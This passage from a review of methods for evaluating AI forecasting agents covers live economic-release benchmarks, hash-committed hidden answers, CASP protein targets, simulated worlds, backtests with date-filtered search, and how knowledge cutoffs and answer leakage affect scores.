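| New home sales | 4.3% | −0.2 | +6.0 (Qwen3-235B) |
| PCE price index (the Fed's target measure) | 3.0% | −7.5 | +0.9 (Claude) |
| Real consumer spending | 1.7% | −0.2 | +1.1 (GPT-5) |
| ISM services index | 1.6% | −1.1 | +0.4 (Qwen3-80B) |
| Producer prices | 1.3% | −0.1 | +2.8 (GPT-5) |
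| Housing starts | 1.0% | −2.1 | −0.3 (Claude) |
| Building permits | 0.6% | +0.7 | +1.9 (GPT-5) |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6% | −1.7 | 0.0 (GPT-5) |
| Durable goods orders | 0.3% | −0.9 | −0.3 (Qwen3-80B) |
| Industrial production | 0.1% | +0.4 | +0.8 (GPT-5) |
| Existing home sales | 0.1% | +1.1 | +2.0 (Qwen3-80B) |

The CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index account for 87% of the average agent's shortfall. Economists leave little room for improvement on inflation, since their consensus was within 0.1 percentage points of the CPI in four months out of five and exactly right on the PCE index in four out of five. The agents also tended to miss sudden reversals. Industrial production fell by 0.5% in March, when all four agents had predicted a rise. Retail sales rose by 1.7% that month, compared with an economists' consensus of 1.4% and final estimates of 0.4% to 0.6% from the agents.

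The agents handled the same evidence differently when estimating March inflation, which came in at 3.3% over twelve months. Qwen3-80B's final estimate was 2.7%, close to the rate excluding food and energy. GPT-5's median estimate was 2.5% between 2 and 7 April. Its estimate jumped to about 3% on 8 April, and its final one was exactly right. Zhao and colleagues link the jump to a report on gasoline stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting, both published that day. But they did not record what the agents searched for, and the main evidence was older. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which uses daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices, was in the winning range of 2.8% or more for all 128 hourly bets on the March figure.

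In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues tested three versions of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. A single agent scored −0.080, the same agent with a financial-analysis plug-in scored −0.055, and a team scored +0.020. One agent in the team researched the figures, a second checked them independently, and a third combined the two estimates. The team did better partly because it stayed closer to the consensus. Actual surprises averaged 0.62σ, while the single agent's implied surprises averaged 0.97σ and were in the right direction only 38% of the time. The team's implied surprises averaged 0.26σ and were in the right direction 54% of the time.

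Zhao and colleagues show that a forecaster beats the consensus exactly when κ < 2φ, where κ is the size of its predicted market moves relative to the actual ones and φ is the correlation between the two. The single agent's φ was slightly negative, so shrinking its predictions could not have made it beat the consensus. The team's lead on the LiveMacro score could be due to chance, since the experiment covered only a month of releases.

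### Could the agents have looked up or copied the answer?

Zhao and colleagues call the design free of contamination by construction, because the agents answer before the agency publishes the figure, so it cannot be in their training data or on a web page they find. To see what happens once the figure is public, they let GPT-5 keep estimating for five days after three releases. Within a day, its unemployment estimates moved from 4.40–4.45% to the official 4.3%, and its GDP estimates from 2.1–2.3% to the official 2.0%. A test on past releases with open web search would therefore mostly measure whether the agent can find the number.

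They also take this as evidence that the agents' earlier mistakes were forecasting errors, not failures to find information. That inference is weaker because news sites report the official figure once it is out, while the useful evidence beforehand is scattered and an agent has to recognize that it matters.

The design does not hide other people's forecasts, so Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying:

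- **Distance.** An agent that copied the consensus would end up on it. The final estimates were a median of 0.42σ away, and the gap did not shrink as the release approached.
- **Revisions.** An agent that copied a forecast would change when it changed. The correlations between the daily changes were mostly weak, with a median size of 0.11 if their signs are ignored, and half of them were negative.
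- **Timing.** GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around updates to the Federal Reserve nowcasts.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but an agent could still start from published forecasts and adjust them. The revision test is weak for the Bloomberg consensus, which appears only in the final week, so there are few changes to compare. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agents could not have found this consensus because only paying subscribers can see it, but in their follow-up they took it from the public calendar on Investing.com, a site that GPT-5 sometimes cited. A cleaner test would remove forecasts and trackers from the search results and measure how much worse the agents do.

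### How much evidence there is

Hourly estimates make the test look larger than it is. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, all of which depended on one published number. The betting results together depend on five numbers: one for GDP, two for the CPI and two for unemployment. Much of the New York Fed's lead on GDP came from 110 consecutive bets on the same range at an average price of 11 cents, which are closer to one good forecast than to 110 separate ones.

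The LiveMacro score covers more releases, but the CPI and the ISM manufacturing index carry 61% of its weight, and each came out only about five times. The ranking of the top models also depends on which estimates are scored. Zhao and colleagues find that GPT-5's score falls from +0.004 to −0.010 when averaged over its last five estimates. When they use the median estimate from the day before each release, it falls to −0.017, behind Qwen3-235B at −0.007.

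Some of the estimates also came before the outcome was settled. The window opens in the last week of the month, when shoppers are still spending, and betting on first-quarter GDP began about a month before the quarter ended. This affects the betting results but not the main LiveMacro score, which uses only the last estimate before each release. To test only settled outcomes, a grader would need to discard every estimate made before the end of the period being measured.

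### Which version of a figure is the answer?

Agencies often revise figures after publishing them. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) reports that the first estimate of US GDP growth for early 2022 was −1.4%, revised to −1.5% a month later and then to −1.6%. It reports an average of 12.9 revisions for each monthly payroll figure since 2000, compared with 5.0 for the CPI and 1.9 for the unemployment rate. The CPI revisions are tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points in the twelve-month rate.

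A nowcasting test should normally score forecasts against the first published value, which comes out on an announced date and is the same for every tester. A revised value is less clearly settled when the forecaster answers, because it also depends on later source data and on methods the agency may still change. LiveMacroEval scores against the official release, which is also what markets react to.

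Scoring against the first published figure rewards forecasters for predicting the agency's early mistakes. Suppose the first report shows 150,000 new jobs and a later one shows 50,000. A forecaster who said 60,000 was nearly right about the economy but loses to one who said 140,000. If the aim is to measure the economy, the tester can score the same forecasts again after a fixed delay. Carriero and colleagues use the data published about six months after each target date, because first releases are noisy and much later revisions would distort the errors. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes forecasting the first value, the value 180 days later, and the likely difference between them, but has not yet run the experiments on real data. The worst choice is to use whatever value the database shows on the day of scoring, because testers who score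 on different days could give the same forecast different scores.

Revisions can also leak into the data a forecaster learns from. Testing a model on 2010 with today's database gives it figures that nobody had in 2010. Archives solve this by keeping every "vintage", meaning the data as they stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive called ALFRED, and *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses another from the Philadelphia Fed. A language model's memory isn't dated this way, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) notes that models asked for past GDP growth return a mix of vintages.

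Agyekum and Obese measured the effect of data revisions by training eight forecasting models of US inflation twice, once on the data available at each date and once on revised data. Accuracy barely differed, but one model relied heavily on the PCE price index when trained on revised data and barely used it otherwise. Changes of base year in the archived index may explain part of that difference.

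Carriero and colleagues built their model, MACROCAST, to avoid using later outcomes or data revisions. They first trained it on about ten million simulated series. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, they then fitted standard economic models to the data vintage available at the time and trained MACROCAST further on data simulated or resampled from it. Each update takes nine minutes because the model has only a million parameters. Some hindsight remains because the rules for transforming each series came from a study of revised data.

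Across 123 US series, MACROCAST's typical error on the current month was about 4% lower than that of a simple model that predicts each month from the one before. For payrolls it was 27% lower. Chronos-2, a much larger model, had a typical error on the current month about 5% lower than the simple model's. But Chronos-2 was trained on real series, so its training data may have included some of the figures it was predicting.

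## How can a test use answers that someone already knows?

Official statistics give a tester only a few outcomes a month. Many other results spend weeks or months in somebody's hands before publication, such as a protein structure that a laboratory has worked out or a finished survey experiment. In a hidden-answer test, the people who hold such results let a tester turn them into questions while they are still secret. The test has five steps:

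1. The examiner obtains an unpublished result, and its holder agrees to keep it secret until a certain date.
2. The examiner writes down the question, the answer and the scoring rule, including what happens if there is a tie or the result proves faulty.
3. Forecasters receive the question and submit forecasts before a deadline.
4. The examiner reveals the answer.
5. The examiner scores every forecast that arrived in time.

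### Proving that nobody changed the answers

An examiner who has seen the forecasts could drop an awkward question or "correct" an answer. A cryptographic hash lets an honest examiner prove they did neither. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

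The examiner puts the questions, answers and scoring rules in one file and publishes its hash before forecasting opens. After the deadline, the examiner publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since before the first forecast.

Short answers need an extra precaution, because a forecaster can guess the contents of the file and check each guess against the hash. If the only unknown part is 33 yes-or-no answers, there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible files, and a gaming graphics card can hash them all in seconds. The examiner therefore adds a long random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it, and reveals the salt along with the answers. To release answers one at a time, the examiner can give each its own salt and hash.

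A matching hash does not show that the answers are correct or that the examiner kept them secret. A dishonest examiner could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal only the file that suits them best, so the examiner should publish a single hash in a dated public record that they can't edit.

### CASP, the protein-structure contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape may take months in a laboratory. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has asked research teams to predict unpublished shapes that laboratories have found or are about to find.

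For the 2026 round, laboratories offered structures that they could hold back for at least four weeks. According to CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, they could also deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, and keep it private for eight weeks by marking it as a CASP target. The organizers released the amino-acid sequences between late April and the end of July. Teams with human experts usually had two weeks to respond and automatic servers had 72 hours, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. The laboratories had to submit the measured structures by 1 September.

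Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the measurements. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge. In an earlier round, the organizers also hid the teams' names until the assessors had presented their results to each other, as Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) explain in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*. Each accepted prediction received a number as a record that the team had made it. This division of labour provides some of the protection of a hash, because mostly different people measure the structures, collect the predictions and judge them.

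One of the main scores, GDT_TS, takes the percentages of the protein's main-chain carbon atoms that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages them. If the four percentages are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score is 82.5. GDT_TS grades a single predicted shape, not a probability, but CASP also asks teams to estimate how accurate each part of their prediction is, so assessors can check something close to calibration.

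For some targets, no one knows the answer yet when teams make their predictions. The protein's shape is settled, but the laboratory may still be working it out, and it sometimes fails. In the 2022 round, five of the 98 targets had no structure by the time of evaluation, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*. The 2006 round largely avoided this problem because most of its targets came from large projects that had already solved them.

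### How CASP handles leaks

Laboratories must not release a paper, preprint, database entry or conference material about a target until the prediction period ends, according to CASP's call for targets. Information still leaks, usually through an early database release. Leaks led to the cancellation of 11 targets in 2004. For 2006 the organizers cut the prediction period for human teams to about three weeks, and cancellations due to leaks fell to four, according to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. The assessors cancelled three more 2006 targets because the measured structures were poor, leaving 95 of the 102 that laboratories had supplied.

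Some difficult targets stayed open longer, so the organizers also set a "soft" deadline at three weeks and encouraged teams to submit a first model by then. If a leak occurred later, only models from the first three weeks would count. They used this rule once in 2006, for target T0295, when the Protein Data Bank released the structure a day before predictions were due to close. The organizers e-mailed teams that every model accepted after 12 June was void, even if the team had received a confirmation (*Latest news from CASP7*, 2006).

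In a later contest between the main rounds, the organizers cancelled target R0004 after the archive released it a week early, according to an e-mail that a forum user quoted in *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*. These rules work because a database release is public and has a date. If a member of the laboratory describes the structure to a friend on a competing team, the organizers have no date from which to discard predictions.

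Because the answers were secret, progress in the field was easy to believe. According to CASP, teams computed the general fold of most proteins correctly for the first time in 2018, and in 2020 many predictions rivalled laboratory measurements. The organizers now look for proteins that programs still model badly. Their rule of thumb for 2026 was that a target isn't hard enough if AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, can already model it well. Average scores from different rounds are therefore hard to compare, and they understate how well the programs do on a typical protein.

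### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to experiments on people. They collected 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans, and prompted GPT-4 to simulate how participants would respond to each version of a survey. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

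The higher figure is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply recalling results, although the published and unpublished studies were different experiments. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right size. A model that predicted every effect at twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on 1,585 comparisons from published AI papers. The system was given descriptions of two methods and asked which would win on more benchmarks. It combined GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a search agent that could read only papers from before June 2024. At least one method in each test comparison was newer than that date. The system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

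Those comparisons were already public, so this was a backtest. For a hidden-answer test, Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas that nobody had put online, taken from an earlier study of whether language models can invent research projects. A language model had generated half of the ideas and human experts the other half. Expert researchers had then run the experiments, which took an average of 103.4 hours per idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with a baseline method and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%).

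Getting 21 right is weak evidence of skill. Coin tosses would pick at least that many winners about 8% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy is 47% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that accurate from chance, a tester would need about 100 pairs, which would take roughly 10,000 hours of expert work.

The result is also hard to interpret because every pair set a new idea against an established baseline. If 21 of the 33 new ideas had failed, always choosing the baseline would also have scored 63.6%. However, Wen and colleagues normally asked each question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and marked contradictory answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would then average only 25%.

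Subject matter is at least as likely as leaked answers on the published papers to explain the fall from 77% to 63.6%. The unpublished ideas were all about prompting language models, and the system scored 64.4% on 45 published comparisons from language research. A majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9% on the same 45, so people find these questions hard too.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) described a benchmark and its set-up to a model without naming the benchmark, then asked it to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored, from 0 to 100. On 1,523 results from 2025 papers, GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for a rule that always gives the average score. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students who each predicted 20 scores were off by an average of 19.6 points, barely better than the same rule's 21.7.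 Park and colleagues found comparable accuracy in a "streaming" test on newly posted papers. Such papers are too recent for the model to have memorised, but they are already public, so the answer stays hidden only if the model can't search for it.

In these tests the wording of a question can also give away the answer. A CASP question is little more than a sequence of amino acids, so its wording can't hint at the answer. Both AI-research tests used descriptions that language models had extracted from papers containing the results. Park and colleagues checked 60 of their descriptions by hand and found that none revealed the score. Subtler hints, such as a fuller or more confident description of the method that worked, are much harder to check for.

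### Simulated worlds

A tester who can't get enough secret results can generate them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, uses Freeciv, an open-source version of the strategy game Civilization. In the first design, from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), several computer-controlled civilizations play against each other until turn 60. A program then writes a report on their cities, money, technology and wars. The forecaster sees only the report and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities one civilization will have at turn 240. The tester runs the game past turn 60, keeps the later turns hidden and scores the forecasts immediately.

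The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely could read the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. Their forecasts were much less accurate. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger version under the same title, with 24 models and two more simulators, Micropolis (the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity) and Starsim (a program that epidemiologists use to model the spread of disease). The main change was to replay each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens is a close estimate of its true probability.

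Replays remove most of the luck from scoring. With a single outcome, the tester can't tell how much of a bad Brier score comes from the forecaster's error and how much from the uncertainty of the question. With 1,000 replays, the tester knows the true probability to within about 3 percentage points and can calculate the error directly. The tester can then detect an error of 5 percentage points on one question, which can take more than a thousand ordinary questions, but still needs many questions to learn how often the forecaster makes such errors.

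Replays are also fast. Ten simulated years of a Micropolis city take about a tenth of a second, so 1,000 replays take less than two minutes.

Lee and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline, which predicts that a world will turn out like the average of the other simulated worlds:

| Type of question | Micropolis: models that beat the baseline | Freeciv: models that beat the baseline |
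|---|---|---|
| Events with a true probability between 5% and 95% | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Events with a true probability of 5% or less | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Quantities | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The Freeciv comparison is rather unfair to the models, because the baseline uses the endings of other games and the models saw only the first 60 turns of one game. Every model overestimated the risk of rare events. In Micropolis, these events had an average probability of 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Measuring such an error well with real events would take years.

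The models are also at a disadvantage because the replays start from the full saved game, while the report leaves things out. If the saved game makes a war almost certain and the report gives no sign of it, even an ideal reader of the report would score badly. But the missing information doesn't fully explain the models' scores. In the disease simulator, a standard set of epidemic equations, using only the numbers in the report, beat 17 of the 24 models.

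Simulation can also answer questions about cause and effect. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that Freeciv is appealing because a tester can load an old save, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave one civilization 500 extra gold or changed its government to a republic. They also used a disease simulator to vaccinate 25%, 50% or 90% of the population, since nobody can observe the same real epidemic both with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

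It is less clear how well scores in simulated worlds predict skill at forecasting real events. Models' rankings closely matched those on two real-world leaderboards but only weakly matched those on the institute's own ForecastBench. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for the models' general ability, the remaining relationships were all too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More capable models mostly scored better in the November tests, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same kind of Freeciv worlds, found that more capable models gave worse forecasts where steady growth could suddenly break down.

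A hash is also more useful with a simulated world, because replaying the same program from the same saved state and random seed (the number that determines every "random" event) always gives the same result. An examiner could publish a hash of the saved state and seed and reveal both after the deadline. Anyone could then rerun the program to check that the answers were correct as well as unchanged. But the simulators are public, so the models have probably read about them in training, and an agent that can run code could download one and run its own approximate replays.

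### Cost, insiders and missing results

Outside simulations, a hidden-answer test depends on other people's expensive work. CASP gets its protein structures from volunteers. In 2024, 56 groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. In return, the laboratories can co-author papers in a special journal issue. CASP also ran into funding difficulties and accepted a one-time gift from Google DeepMind, whose software its assessors have judged. The gift was unrestricted, but a test's independence is easier to defend when its funding doesn't come from a company whose software it evaluates.

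Insiders are a problem because people with access to unpublished results are often close to the forecasters. Chenglei Si, for example, was an author of both the study that produced the 35 research ideas and the paper that tested a system on them. There is no sign that this overlap affected the result, and it may have made the test possible. A stricter test would have a third party hold the answers until the developers had submitted their system's choices.

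CASP lets laboratories keep their measurements confidential after the assessment, and when they do, outsiders must trust the published scores. But a test built from unpublished results can include failed experiments, which journals often leave out. A test built only from published papers would make new methods look more successful than they are, and a forecaster could score well by always predicting that the new method will succeed. CASP has a similar problem when it cancels targets whose structures laboratories failed to determine. If those proteins are also the hardest to predict, the remaining targets make the predictors look better than they are.

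Finally, each hidden answer works only once, so CASP needs a new set of structures for every round.

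## How do you test a model on the past as if it were the future?

Hidden answers are scarce, but the public record of the past few months contains far more outcomes. A backtest can ask the model about any of these outcomes it has not learned, as if the question were still open.

### One backtest, step by step

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics released the answer on 13 August. A tester who wants to use this question in December 2026 would go through six steps:

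1. Choose a question that has resolved. By now it should have resolved whichever way it went, because otherwise the fact that it has resolved is itself a clue.
2. Check that the answer came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model whose training data stop in April passes, and one whose data run to September fails.
3. Set the information cutoff. Wang and colleagues use 1 July, when the quarter had ended but nobody had published the figure.
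4. Give the model only evidence from before that date, or no evidence at all if the aim is to see what it can do from memory.
5. Ask for a probability and record it.
6. Score it. A forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 if growth exceeded 0.6% and 0.16 if it did not.

The model's knowledge cutoff has to come before the information cutoff as well as before the resolution, so the check in step 2 is not quite enough. Suppose the information cutoff is 1 January, the question resolves in June, and the model's training data stop in April. The training data don't contain the answer, but they do contain months of news that nobody had on 1 January.

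### The admissibility condition

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, put these requirements into one condition. Let κ_M be the knowledge cutoff of model M, χ_i the information cutoff for question i, and τ_i the date on which the question resolves. The question is admissible for that model if

κ_M ≤ χ_i < τ_i.

The left-hand inequality keeps news from after the information cutoff out of the model's memory, and the right-hand one keeps information from the day of resolution out of its search results. When a question fails the condition for some model, Ma and colleagues exclude the question and log the reason instead of counting it as a wrong answer.

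Ma and colleagues tested 27 configurations (15 models, each with one to four reasoning settings) on 300 questions that resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026. Each configuration answered every question three times. The latest knowledge date they recorded for any model was 10 March, and the earliest information cutoff was 11 March, so every question was admissible for every model.

The search cutoff was the day before the question resolved, and the model could find only material dated up to and including that day. The testing software added this limit to each search, so the model could not change it. Date limits on search engines often fail, so a second language model discarded any result that mentioned something after the cutoff. This second model received the search result and the cutoff date but not the question, so it could not favour results that pointed towards the answer.

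The models chose answers from a list and gave no probabilities. The 27 configurations scored from 57.7 to 68.7 out of 100, and random guessing would average 34. In a separate comparison of four models, the scores were 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search, and 72 to 73 with the date limit but no filter. Removing the filter added 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst configurations. Some of that gain may have been legitimate, because the filter also discarded schedules and predictions that a forecaster could have read at the time. An audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter found 137 (1.37%) that reported a fact from after the cutoff.

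### The Monaco question

One question was which drivers would finish in the top three of the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so models could retrieve anything dated up to 7 June, including a report published that day that named the top three. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex searched for the race results, found the report and named all three drivers correctly in all three attempts. On its default setting, it did not search. It guessed from the general strength of the drivers and teams, and got all three drivers wrong in every attempt.

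The question satisfied the admissibility condition. The trouble was that τ_i recorded when the question resolved and not when the answer first became public. If π_i is the first day on which anyone could read the answer, the condition should be

κ_M ≤ χ_i < π_i.

An outcome that is settled but unpublished still passes this test, as it should. The audit's 1.37% excludes leaks like the Monaco one, because the auditors counted only facts dated after the cutoff, and the race report was dated on the cutoff day.

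Ma and colleagues kept the Monaco question in their results because dropping questions after reading the models' answers would change what the test measures. It is better to look for such questions beforehand. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) cut a set of 1,499 questions to 1,417 before testing, partly to remove any whose outcome people could have known before the question was posed.

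### Time capsules

A tester who stores the evidence before the answer exists doesn't need to filter it later. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, does this with what it calls time capsules. When it writes a question, its research agents collect everything they can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses, according to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*. The company stores the pages, and the forecasting agent later searches only that collection. Its search tool, RetroSearch, sends the agent's query to a live search engine, drops every result that isn't in the collection, and writes new summaries of the rest from the stored text. The live search engine still determines the order of the results, and that order may hint at the answer.

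*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FutureSearch staff, introduced the method. Liptay and colleagues describe the benchmark's second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of that year and an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. The average Brier scores were 0.131 for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.151 for GPT-5.4 and 0.165 for Grok 4.20. A system that combined several techniques, such as averaging repeated runs, scored 0.119 on nearly the same questions.

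Because the evidence never changes, a developer can alter one part of an agent, run it again and compare the two versions question by question. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports a cost of about $1 per forecast, or $2,000 for a full pass over the 1,907 questions it had at the time, with results within hours. A difference of 0.010 between two agents had a margin of error of about 0.003.

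Testers can also trace a bad forecast to its cause. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave 30%, and the chamber approved the bill on 29 October. The agent's 17 searches were about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a reason to pass the bill quickly. The combined system took the summit into account and gave 70%. Liptay and colleagues used forecasts like these, made without knowledge of the outcome, to separate errors of judgment from bad luck.

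A time capsule has to be made before its question resolves, so nobody can make one for a past period. Wang and colleagues instead use a general archive collected independently of the questions, which lets them write questions for any past date it covers. It holds about 20.1 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and the last versions of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. They add live web pages after a language model has checked that each was public before the cutoff, and this check withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. On their 287 questions, retrieval improved the scores of all eight models tested with it, and the best agent's Brier score was about 31% lower than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Some questions fell short of the method's standard because their writers could see the outcomes.

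*FutureSim* (2026) uses a similar archive of 7.36 million news articles but gives the agent only 7.12 million at the start. The rest arrive day by day over 88 simulated days, from January to March 2026, as questions resolve. This tests whether an agent can update its beliefs as news arrives. Agents give short answers with no options to choose from, and the best agent got 25% of the questions right.

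### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from Polymarket and its evidence from an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, drawn from 20 communities and dated January 2024 to January 2026. Every document carries the exact time it was created, and the database checks that time against the cutoff on each request, so an agent can't get around the limit by rewording its query. The cutoff is the day before the market closes or 31 January 2026, when the archive ends, whichever is earlier. For most markets the cutoff was 31 January, and the median gap between cutoff and close was 23 days.

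Polymarket adds a human benchmark, since the market price at the cutoff is a forecast that traders made from information available at the time.

Ye and colleagues tested nine fairly small models with publicly downloadable weights on 216 markets, with and without access to the archive. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

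The effect of retrieval depended heavily on the subject. Across eight models in total, it corrected 16 more sports forecasts than it spoiled, but in entertainment it spoiled 31 more than it corrected. Most of those entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models usually answered no without retrieval, but with it they found fans predicting a hit and took their enthusiasm as a reason to answer yes.

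The way Ye and colleagues chose the markets probably makes retrieval look more helpful than it would be on open questions. They kept only markets where a language model judged that Reddit had strong evidence before the event, and that model scored the evidence by how well it supported the side that turned out to be right. Open questions can't be filtered this way, because nobody can yet tell which discussions will prove misleading. The 216 markets they kept are also split almost evenly between yes and no, while 83% of the resolved markets they started from ended in no.

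### When does a model's knowledge end?

All these designs depend on the date in κ_M, which usually comes from the developer. As Paleka and colleagues point out, developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to help separate training data from test questions. The date may cover only the main training text and miss newer facts in examples the developer collected later to refine the model.

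Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct summit. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed. But a model may have information about an event even when it replies that it has no record of it.

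FutureSearch measured the cutoffs of three models whose developers don't publish them. It asked the models about events with known dates, told them to answer "unknown" when unsure, and used the last month each model got right as its cutoff. When it asked the models directly for their cutoffs, two gave dates that were months off and the third did not answer.

The stated date can also be later than what a model can recall. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but FutureSearch found that it got none of five questions about events that month right, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and its recall seemed to fade around March. This mattered for the third edition of FutureSearch's benchmark, whose 2,386 questions have information cutoffs in late April or May 2026. The table gives the average error on a scale that works like the Brier score:

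| Agent built on | Training data end | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.132 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | April 2026 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 0.137 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | November 2025 (estimate) | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 0.142 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | June 2025 (estimate) | 0.149 |
| GLM-5.3 | July 2025 (estimate) | 0.149 |

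Ma and colleagues' condition would exclude the late-April questions for Claude Opus 5. FutureSearch kept them after several checks. The model's lead over the others did not grow on questions closest to its training period, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them, so it probably didn't remember many outcomes. FutureSearch says it can't rule out that the model still benefited from knowing the spring's news better, which would help it search for the right things.

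The release date is a safer bound than the stated cutoff. If the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, don't change after release, they can't contain information from after that date. A tester can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model, but has to trust the provider not to update a hosted one. Ma and colleagues warn that they could not detect such updates between their runs. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise.

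Even when a model's weights are fixed, later facts can reach it along with the question. Many chat products add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. Testers can usually avoid this by using the model's developer interface, where they write the system prompt themselves. They also need to switch off any built-in web search, as Wang and colleagues did.

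Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested came out after the information cutoff of 1 July, so their release dates don't rule out that they had learned the outcomes in training. Wang and colleagues argue that no model seemed to know the outcomes, because the best Brier score without retrieval was about 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. That rules out widespread memorisation but not a moderate amount, since a model that remembered 19% of the answers perfectly and said 50% on the rest would get the same score.

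### The shrinking pool

Each new model is trained on more of the past, so fewer old questions can test it. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a tester has 1,600 questions, 100 for each month from August 2025 through November 2026, and that each question opened and resolved within its month. The next table uses four of the cutoffs above, assumes that the training data run to the end of the cutoff month, and adds an imaginary new model. The last column applies the earlier formula, in which detecting a forecaster who is always off by d takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions, with p = 0.7.

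| Model | Training data end | Usable months | Usable questions | Smallest detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | July 2025 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 1,600 | 4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | February to November 2026 | 1,000 | 5.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | May to November 2026 | 700 | 6.9 points |
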